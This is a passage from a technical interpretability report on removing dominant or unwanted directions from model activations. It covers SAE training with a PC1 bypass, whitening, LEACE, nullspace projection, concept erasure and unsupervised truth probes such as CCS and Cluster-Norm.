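FVU(rest) ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w)

For the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs mentioned earlier, w is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the FVU outside PC1 is about 0.33. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model tested.

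Many published SAEs avoid most of the problem. The error outside PC1 was typically 2 to 5% higher than the total error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, and about twice the total error in Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs first divide each activation by its length, which keeps massive activations from dominating. The error outside PC1 was about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope, but its developers had excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan left out the largest 0.8% of activations at early and middle layers, the two errors were nearly equal.

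### Taking PC1 out of training and putting it back

Their remedy, called the bypass, has three steps:

1. Centre each activation and subtract its component along PC1.
2. Train the SAE to rebuild the remainder.
3. Add the mean and the original PC1 component back before passing the result to the model.

The last step is essential, because replacing the PC1 component with its overall average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61. Doing the same to random directions changed either model's loss by less than 0.01. Using a separate average for each position in the text brought Llama's loss back to 2.60 but Qwen's only down to 4.44, so Llama seems to need only a constant that depends on position.

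In the models whose top features had been unstable, the bypass raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations at once, such as those from two layers. Removing PC1 from both sets raised sharing from about 3% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction instead left it at 1–3%.

The SAEs also rebuilt the rest of the activation more accurately, mainly in Qwen. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9%, and the harm from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output fell by 44%. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8 to 4.9%. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but when the SAE was given one fewer coefficient to compensate, 99% of the gain remained in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models.

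PC1's share of the variance does not explain why Qwen gained so much more, since the share is also about 97% in GPT-2. The difference is in how the SAEs used their 64 coefficients. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of the 64 on features partly aligned with PC1 in all three models. On all other tokens, it used about three in GPT-2, one in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen. Removing PC1 freed a large part of the SAE's capacity on ordinary text only in Qwen. The first prediction is correct in that SAEs can benefit from removing a dominant direction, but the direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much they benefit.

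### How much of the gain is a better ranking

The table compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that use the bypass. For the interpretability score, one language model described each of the 100 most important features from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Model | PC1's share | Top 50 shared | Error outside PC1 | Interpretability |
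|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.52 → 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% → 73% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.47 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.84 → 0.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6% → 92% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.55 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87% → 93.5% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92% → 94.5% | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.76 → 0.77 |

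Little changed in the two Gemma models, whose top features were already stable. Interpretability scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and they fell again when the two language models swapped roles. In GPT-2, a random sample of features scored 0.75 with or without the bypass, which suggests that the top features improved because the ranking no longer selected tiles.

Other results support this reading. Across the whole dictionary of features, sharing stayed between 44% and 68% whether or not the SAE used the bypass. Leaving partly aligned features out of an ordinary SAE's ranking, without retraining, raised sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when measuring importance was enough to raise sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

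The overlap in top features also depends on how importance is measured. Instead of setting a feature to zero, one can replace its value with another positive value that it takes elsewhere. When features were ranked this way, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 shared 83% of their top 50, compared with 85% for SAEs with the bypass. In Pythia-1.4B the figures were 27.5% and 95.5%, so setting features to zero isn't the only cause of the instability.

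Delisle and Tan also trained probes on 20 SAE features to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy differed by less than one point between the two kinds of SAE in every model, and differences on single tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy of probes on the full activation by less than 0.2 points in all eight models, and probes on PC1 alone did about as well as guessing.

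This result agrees with the prediction that removing a dominant direction does little for a trained linear probe, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers averaged each text's activations over up to 64 tokens. Every text has a first token, so a direction that mainly marks the first token could hardly have helped distinguish topics.

The gains in steering were modest. Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Success rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen, and stayed at about 64% in Gemma-2-2B. Excluding the partly aligned features from an ordinary SAE's ranking worked about as well, with 31.9%, 9.0% and 4.2% in the first three models. In a second task, changing who is given something, neither method succeeded more than 4% of the time outside GPT-2.

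### Whitening

Whitening rescales all the principal components to similar variances instead of deleting the strongest. If λᵢ is the variance of component i and vᵢ its direction, the new coordinates are

yᵢ = vᵢ·(x − x̄) ÷ √(λᵢ + ε)

Without ε, whitening could amplify noise in the weakest components, as Davidson and Qi's reshaping can. Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of λ₁, which limits how much whitening can amplify them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening with this ε reduces PC1's share of the variance from 99.9% to roughly 10%, so PC1 is still much stronger than a typical component.

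With 64 coefficients in total, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 in Qwen by 39.4%, slightly more than the bypass (37.6%). The two reductions were nearly equal in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening increased the error by about 1%, while the bypass reduced it by about 1%. Whitening also raised Qwen's total error to 2.4 times that of an ordinary SAE, because training no longer gave PC1 much extra weight. This did not visibly harm the model's predictions, since the loss was 2.465 with either method.

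Whitening might have an advantage. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, which found that whitening improved probes that use only a few SAE features. The bypass did not improve such probes. Whitening also doesn't require choosing how many components to remove.

### Removing more than one component

If several dominant directions obscure weaker concepts, removing more components might keep improving the results. Delisle and Tan removed more components in Pythia-160M and measured how many of the top 50 features two runs shared.

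| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 shared | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Almost all of the gain comes from removing PC1, and removing between 2 and 50 components brings no steady improvement. The experiment is small, with two runs on one model, and a single feature accounts for two percentage points. It also measures only whether features recur, so it doesn't show whether removing more components exposed new concepts.

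In some models, leaving out the first token of each text removes the dominant direction without any projection. This reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In these two models, a few unusual tokens had produced the dominance, and no strong concept was hiding weaker ones in the rest of the text. With the first token left out, PC1's share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B.

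PC1's share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it was 5% in the initial token vectors, about 93% from the fourth layer to the sixth, and 6% after the final normalisation. In copies of the model with random weights, it stayed near 4 or 5% throughout, so training produces the dominance.

### When dominant components contain useful information

PC1 sometimes carries content. Delisle and Tan tested how well a linear readout could predict a token's position in the text (on a logarithmic scale) before and after removing PC1. The share of variance predicted fell from 97% to 68% in Gemma-2-9B and from 95% to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B or Pythia-1.4B. In Llama, the share of variance predicted for how surprising the next token would be also fell, from 55% to 19%. Both losses in Llama probably come from the first token, which has an extreme position and a next token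 that is hard to guess.

In every model, PC1 predicted at most 1.4% of the variance in log word frequency, and removing it barely worsened the readout. PC1 is still somewhat related to frequency in Pythia-1.4B, where ranking tokens by the size of their PC1 component gave a correlation of about 0.54 with their frequency rank. But the argument for removing PC1 from word vectors, that it mostly measures frequency, does not apply to these models.

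Removing dominant components can also change how a model answers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat multiple-choice questions about everyday science. They collected each prompt's last-token activation at the 12th layer, where the model's representation was changing rapidly, and subtracted the top components before the model continued.

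Without PC1, the model dropped its usual introductory phrases and answered directly. The meaning of the answer stayed the same in 87% of cases. Removing the top three components had a larger effect in the worked example, where the model gave reasons for and against each option instead of only stating a conclusion. Removing ten changed little more than the wording, and removing more than ten gradually made the reasoning worse. The same edits at the 6th or 20th layer did not affect the final answers.

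Liu and colleagues conclude that PC1 mainly determines the format of the answer and that the next two components help turn reasons into a conclusion. The evidence about format is fairly good, but the claim about reasoning is weaker because it rests on a case study of one model, and they did not compare the results with removing random directions of similar size. Any large enough change to an activation might alter the style of an answer, whatever the removed directions contain.

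Both studies say they removed the top principal components, but they removed different things. Delisle and Tan's activations include first tokens, where massive values occur. Liu and colleagues used only last tokens, most of which would not have massive values, so their first principal component could reflect differences between prompts. The dominant directions depend on which tokens and texts are used, so some researchers compute the components from neutral text instead.

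Liu and colleagues also report that the largest variances were nearly identical, which made it hard to match individual components from one layer to the next. Under the fourth prediction, such components are arbitrary mixtures, so assigning separate roles to the second and third is risky. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the components changed from sample to sample, which would test the prediction directly. The loss of position information fits the second prediction, that removing a direction weakens any concept that overlaps with it. But these experiments did not measure how strongly a named weaker concept overlapped or correlated with the removed component, so the sizes of the predicted losses remain untested.

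## Removing directions chosen with labels or reference data

A researcher can't distinguish an unwanted concept from the target concept by variance alone, so removing the top components may remove the target too. To reduce this risk, the researcher can compute the components from other data in which the target concept does not vary, or use labels for the unwanted concept to find its direction.

### Contrastive PCA

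Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, compare two data sets. The target data contain the structure of interest. The background data contain only the variation that the researcher wants to ignore. If C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the target and the background, the method looks for the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_X v − α·vᵀC_Y v

which is the variance along v in the target data minus α times the variance along v in the background. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y. With α = 0 this is ordinary PCA. As α goes to infinity, it becomes a projection onto the directions where the background has no variance at all, followed by PCA.

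For the four groups at (±3, ±1), if the background data vary as much as the target data along the first axis and not at all along the second, the axes score 9 − 9α and 1, respectively. The weaker concept therefore ranks first when α exceeds 8/9.

A background like this also helps with correlated concepts, where removing PC1 or the difference in class means left mainly the exceptions to the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8 between s and t, the leading contrastive direction gives the following readings:

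| α | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89s + 0.78t |
| 2 | 0.67s + 0.98t |
| 10 | 0.09s + 1.00t |

A large α recovers the weak concept t almost perfectly. In the background data, the strong concept s varies while t stays constant, and labels for s in the target data cannot provide that information.

But α can also be too large. Because real background data vary at least slightly in every direction, a very large α makes the method pick the directions where the background varies least, whether or not the target data vary there. Abid and colleagues therefore try 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000, group the resulting subspaces by similarity, and plot the data for one representative of each group.

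"Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis" first demonstrates its method on handwritten 0s and 1s pasted onto photographs of grass. The top two ordinary principal components mostly reflected the grass and did not separate the digits. Contrastive PCA subtracts α times the covariance of a background dataset from the covariance of the data before computing components. With other photographs of grass as the background and α = 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bikes or the sky worked about as well, so the background needs only a roughly similar covariance.

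Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, applied the method to protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, with untreated mice as the background. It separated mice with Down syndrome from the others better than eight other methods. The evidence in both examples is a plot judged by eye. The researchers warn that the method has no test of statistical significance, so any pattern it finds needs a separate check. According to de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, few people have adopted the method because it requires tuning α.

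### Emotion vectors and neutral text

Anthropic researchers used neutral text as reference data when they looked for emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recipe of Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, has four steps:

1. List 171 emotion words, and have the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion.
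2. Average the residual stream activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
3. Average these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean over all emotions. The result is one vector per emotion.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, compute the principal components of those activations, and take as many as are needed to explain 50% of the variance. Project them out of the emotion vectors.

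To measure an emotion in new text, one takes the inner product of the emotion vector with the text's activation. The recipe edits only the emotion vector, but the reading is the same as if it had edited the activation. An orthogonal projection P is a symmetric matrix, so

(Pv)·x = v·(Px)

For example, projecting out (2, 1) turns the vector v = (3, 4) into (−1, 2) and the activation x = (5, 0) into (1, −2). Then (−1, 2)·(5, 0) = (3, 4)·(1, −2) = −5.

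The two operations do differ in their effect on cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the activation. Projection shortens the activation, so cosines change by a factor that varies from text to text. This kind of removal also leaves the model's own activations intact, so it can't cause the damage that Delisle and Tan saw when they replaced Qwen's PC1 component with its average.

Sofroniew and colleagues added the projection because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings. Even a small overlap between an emotion vector and a dominant direction can cause this. Suppose an emotion vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.1 with a neutral component whose standard deviation is 50. The component then adds variation unrelated to emotion to the reading, with a standard deviation of 5. Projecting out the component removes this variation and shortens the vector by only 0.5%.

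Sofroniew and colleagues report in a footnote that the projection reduced some of the token-to-token noise, but that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. The benefit was modest, probably because steps 2 and 3 had already removed most of the confounds. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so subtracting the mean over all emotions largely removes the effect of topic, along with anything else the stories all share.

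The final vectors affect the model's behaviour. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. But these tests used only the projected vectors, so they don't show what the projection contributed.

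How much the 50% rule removes also varies by model. When massive activations cause PC1 to account for more than half of the variance, the rule removes only PC1 and leaves all the ordinary variation between neutral texts.

### Iterative nullspace projection

If labels for the unwanted concept exist, one can use iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the labels, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

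*Null It Out* tested the method on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women, and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could initially tell the two gendered groups apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. The agreement between gender and the two clusters that k-means found also fell, from 100% (a perfect match) to 0.31%. But a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

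Learned directions worked better than ones chosen by hand. Removing ten differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she" left a linear classifier 80.7% accurate, while ten rounds of the iterative method reduced its accuracy to 54.4%.

The same paper measured what happens to a second concept. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the unwanted concept was the tweet's dialect, either African American or Standard American English. The researchers varied how strongly the two were associated by changing what share of the happy tweets were in African American English and giving the sad tweets the complementary share.

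| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of the loss is intended. In the last row, a classifier could get 80% right from dialect alone, and removal is supposed to eliminate this cue. But a classifier that ignored dialect should still reach about 75%, as it did when the two concepts were unrelated. The drop to 67% means the method also removed information about sentiment.

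### Why classifiers remove the wrong directions

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* explains this damage for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest points. In the paper's set-up, the unwanted concept and the task have separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone predict it perfectly. The classifier still gives weight to the task's coordinates if they also predict the concept correctly for the points nearest the boundary.

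In a small example, the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes profession. Most people are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few exceptions are at (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone predicts gender perfectly with a margin of 1. A classifier along (1, 1) also predicts everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin finds this direction instead. Projecting it out moves all the typical people to the same point, which erases both their gender and their profession. The exceptions end up on opposite sides of that point, so their gender can still be read without error.

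The paper proves that, in the general case, the first projection either mixes the concept features with the task features or damages only the task features, and later rounds cannot undo this. Each round that finds a new direction in which the activations vary also shortens them, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

Experiments on natural language inference, sentiment, tweets and synthetic data agreed with the theory. The more strongly the task and the concept were correlated, the more task information iterative nullspace projection removed, until the task classifier performed at chance. Even when a classifier had not used the concept, the edit made it either start using the concept or lose accuracy. This is a problem for studies that remove a concept and treat any drop in performance as evidence that the model was using it.

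### One projection instead of many

A max-margin classifier's direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary, whereas the difference between class means depends on all the points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the two on the same word vectors. With two classes, a single projection along the difference in means reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while the iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. A nonlinear network recovered gender 81.6% of the time after the single projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of the iterative method, so the extra rounds did not make gender harder to recover.

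They did cause more change elsewhere. For 40 random words, the researchers listed the three nearest neighbours before and after removal. The single projection replaced 8 of the 120 neighbours and the iterative method replaced 43. (The mean has its own weakness, which is that a few outliers can pull it away from most of the points.)

One result seemed to favour the longer procedure. After 35 rounds, the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. That looks like a weaker concept, meaning, emerging once a stronger one is gone. But most of the improvement came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions:

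| What was removed | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.373 |
| Difference in means | 0.385 |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| Difference in means, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 35 rounds of the iterative method | 0.489 |

Removing gender therefore explains little of the gain. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the gain to having fewer dimensions. More specifically, it may come from removing dominant directions, because they weighted their random directions by the variance of the principal components, which favours dominant ones. Removing 35 such directions resembles removing the top components, which also improved similarity scores for Mu and Viswanath. Under either explanation, a researcher who had tested only the gender directions would have wrongly attributed the gain to removing gender.

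### LEACE

The single projection gives both classes the same mean, which is exactly what it takes to stop linear predictors. Many other linear maps do this too. *LEACE* derives the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

1. Centre the activations and whiten them, so that every direction has the same variance.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels. There are at most k − 1 of them for k classes.
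3. Take each activation's component along these directions, reverse the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

As a formula,

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

where W whitens the data, P projects onto the directions from step 2, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE and the single projection both subtract a multiple of the difference between the class means. The single projection sets the multiple by how far the activation extends along that difference, while LEACE sets it by the best linear prediction of the label.

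In the earlier example, the activation is (X + n, n), where X is the unwanted concept and n has a standard deviation of 0.5. The single projection leaves (0, n). LEACE subtracts only the best linear prediction of X, which is X itself, and leaves (n, n). Both remove X completely, but the mean squared change is 1.25 for the single projection and 1 for LEACE. If a weaker concept is part of n, LEACE leaves it with twice as much variance as the single projection does.

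LEACE's guarantee against linear predictors covers the data used to fit the map, but not new data or nonlinear predictors. He et al. tested both limits on photographs of celebrities. Their score was the probability that a probe ranks a random image with a given attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the map. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 across four image models, while small nonlinear networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, so most of the information remained in a form that linear probes could not read.

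### What removal says about a language model

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection when a concept has many classes. The LEACE paper compared the two methods on BERT, an early language model, by removing information about each word's part of speech, which had 18 possible values. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common value. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which a linear classifier could do no better than that guess.

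The choice of method also changed which layer of BERT appeared to rely most on part of speech. Removal did the most harm at layer 6 with the iterative method and at layer 11 with LEACE.

In a larger test, the researchers removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. They fitted the maps in order, so each accounted for the earlier edits. They compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that also equalises the class means but does not adjust for correlations between directions. The table shows the error in predicting text, in bits per byte.

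| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing the same number of random directions did little harm, so the directions related to part of speech matter to these models. LEACE and SAL both hide part of speech from linear predictors, so the gap between them must be damage to other information. The increase under LEACE may also include some of this damage. A word's part of speech is closely tied to the word's identity and to what is likely to follow, and LEACE removes any part of those concepts that shares a direction with part of speech.

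### Removing language identity

Texts in several languages are a good case for removal, because the language of each text is known and the same content can appear in any of them. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, where a model represents each document as a single vector and similar documents lie close together. They used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. In a multilingual model, E5, PC1 separated the German summaries from the French ones almost perfectly, so a search for similar documents tended to find texts in the same language.

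Fan and colleagues applied LEACE with language as the label. In one multilingual search task, the matching document was the top result in 83% of searches, up from 18%. This agrees with the first prediction, though the test is about as favourable as it can be because language is dominant, the summaries are parallel and so make language nearly independent of content, and the search uses a similarity score that adds up all directions. With only two languages, projecting out PC1 without labels would probably have worked nearly as well.

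They also tested clustering, with the source of a text as the unwanted concept. They pooled newspaper articles, executive orders and summaries of US congressional bills, and used k-means to sort them into 21 clusters, the number of policy topics in the data. Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. With all three sources pooled, removing the source concept raised purity from 0.33 to 0.48 in one of the better models and from 0.21 to 0.30 in one of the weakest. Purity rose in all 40 combinations of models and sources, though in one case only from 0.289 to 0.290.

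These gains are smaller than in the search task. Unlike the court summaries, the documents are not translations of each other, and newspapers and executive orders probably cover different mixes of topics. Fan and colleagues assume in deriving their method that content and source are uncorrelated, and they point out that LEACE can distort the content if the two are correlated. The distortion did not seem to affect other uses, since the edited embeddings did no worse on a standard benchmark of unrelated search tasks.

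### Damage to related concepts

The chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied are a much less favourable case, because 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, compared with 1% of the others. Using LEACE to remove the tube concept lowered a linear probe's score for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A nonlinear network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information that the linear probe could no longer use was still present. Their remedy removes only the difference between images with and without tubes that share a diagnosis, and it kept the linear score at 0.865.

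For most of the 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, the association was weak, and the average loss for linear probes was below 0.02. He and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the main part of the loss from measurements made before the removal. The formula accounted for at least 92% of the variation between pairs.

A cruder method made the unwanted concept, the presence of a tube, easier to detect. For each image labeled as showing a tube, it subtracts the average difference between images with and without tubes. Because most patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, that average also includes much of the difference between the diagnoses. Among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting it therefore shifts the images with tubes by an amount that makes them detectable. A nonlinear network's score for detecting tubes within a diagnosis rose by 0.07 to 0.14 compared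 with the unedited images.

Editing a model's weights to stop it from producing a concept can cause similar damage. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) reports a test on an image generator edited to stop producing cats. A separate model checked whether the generator's pictures showed what the prompt asked for. The share that did fell from 100% to 14% for "cat", from 90% to 47% for "British Shorthair", a breed of cat, and from 84% to 42% for "panther". It fell only from 100% to 94% for "tiger" and stayed at 100% for "house". This fits the second prediction if the generator represents panthers and cats in similar directions, but the test did not measure that overlap.

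Two recent methods try to limit the damage by restricting the edit. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) assumes that natural activations occupy only a small, structured region of the space. It uses a classifier to find the change that would hide a concept, then keeps only the part of that change that lies within that region. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, its best version hid concepts from nonlinear classifiers better than earlier methods did.

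In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) remove knowledge of a subject, such as Harry Potter, from language models. Their method splits the initial vectors of related tokens into components that few tokens share, and subtracts only the components specific to the subject. They combined it with earlier methods that edit other weights. Adding it to one of these in Gemma-2-2B made removal both more complete and more precise. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased subject fell from 33% to 29%, where chance is 25%, while accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, rose from 71% to 82%.

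Even so, much of the knowledge was recoverable. When researchers used only the earlier methods, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 to 76% of the questions correctly after brief training on a few paragraphs about the erased subject. With the best combination, it answered 35% correctly after the same training.

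## Removing distracting concepts from unsupervised truth probes

LEACE and iterative nullspace projection need labels for the unwanted concept. Labels are harder to get when the target is truth, because people may not know which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched a model's activations for truth without labels. Other researchers then planted stronger concepts in the data to test whether the search would find those instead, and whether removing them would let it find truth. These researchers know both the planted concepts and the right answers, so their experiments are the closest test of the clustering idea on language models.

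### Contrast-consistent search

The method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two answers are "positive" and "negative".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token, x⁺ and x⁻.
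3. Subtract the mean of all the x⁺ from each x⁺, and the mean of all the x⁻ from each x⁻. This is the normalisation step.
4. Train a linear probe that converts an activation into a probability p that the text is true, by minimising the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, discourages this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputting 0.5 for both texts gives 0.25.

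The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so accuracy on a test set can't fall below 50%.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a supervised probe. In one model, UnifiedQA, showing wrong answers before each question lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

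A simpler variant did almost as well, averaging 70.1%. It takes the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for every pair after normalisation, finds PC1 of the differences, and splits them at zero along it. Given that score, truth was often the dominant direction among the differences.

### What the normalisation removes

The normalisation is itself a removal of a dominant concept. Suppose that the activations of a pair are

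x⁺ = q + e + b·t·w and x⁻ = q − e − b·t·w

where q is everything the two texts share, e is the effect of the answer word, and w is the direction of truth. The value of t is 1 if the first answer is right and −1 if the second is. The difference is 2e + 2b·t·w. The answer word has the same effect in every pair, so subtracting the means deletes e. If the right answers are evenly balanced, t averages zero and the truth term survives.

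If the first answer were right in every pair, the normalisation would delete truth as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with solutions to school mathematics problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS and the principal-component variant did much worse than with a balanced set. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with the balanced set. The formula predicts failure in both cases, so it must leave something out. If the size of the truth term varies between solutions, for example, subtracting its mean would not delete it completely.

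Even with balanced answers, the normalisation removes only one distraction, the answer word. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubted that this was enough to ensure the probe would find truth.

### Planted words and planted opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe has zero loss if it gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property, so the proof doesn't show which property CCS will find in practice.

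They therefore introduced a property by adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, every unsupervised method's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Instead, k-means and the principal-component variant separated the prompts by the added word with high accuracy. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, varied more, but many separated the prompts by the added word perfectly.

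The second distraction was more realistic. Each prompt contained a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in the 11-billion-parameter T5, but several mentions were necessary in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

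A supervised linear probe could still read truth well in all these experiments, which agrees with the prediction that a dominant concept hides a weaker one from clustering but not from a trained probe. Which concept had the most variance also determined what the unsupervised methods found. When Farquhar and colleagues added the same two words to a task about the topics of short texts, PC1 still separated right answers from wrong ones in Chinchilla, and the words appeared only in PC2. The principal-component variant and k-means found the right answers on that task.

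### Why a shared word does not cancel

Both texts in a pair end in "Banana" or both end in "Shed", so the word should belong to the shared part q and vanish from the difference. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that it survives because models also represent combinations of concepts. If the effect of the answer word depends on which word follows it, the difference after normalisation becomes

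2a·s·u + 2b·t·w

where s is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and u is the direction of the combination. This is the model with one strong and one weak concept from earlier in the report. If a is larger than b, PC1 is u.

Alice's opinion is an example of such a combination. One text in each pair repeats her word ("positive" after "Alice thinks it is positive") and the other contradicts it, so a probe that only detects repetition would satisfy the loss perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether the probe detects this repetition or Alice's opinion.

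Like the principal-component variant, CCS tends to find directions with high variance. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on five data sets with only one of the two CCS losses at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, which does not use the logic of negation, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. A probe can be confident only if its readings are far from zero, so training for confidence favours directions along which the activations vary most.

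### Cluster-Norm

Laurito and colleagues remove the distraction by clustering. Their method, Cluster-Norm, replaces the normalisation step of CCS:

1. Average the two activations of each pair, (x⁺ + x⁻)/2.
2. Cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the x⁺ from each x⁺ and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the x⁻.
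4. Train CCS or the principal-component variant on the result.

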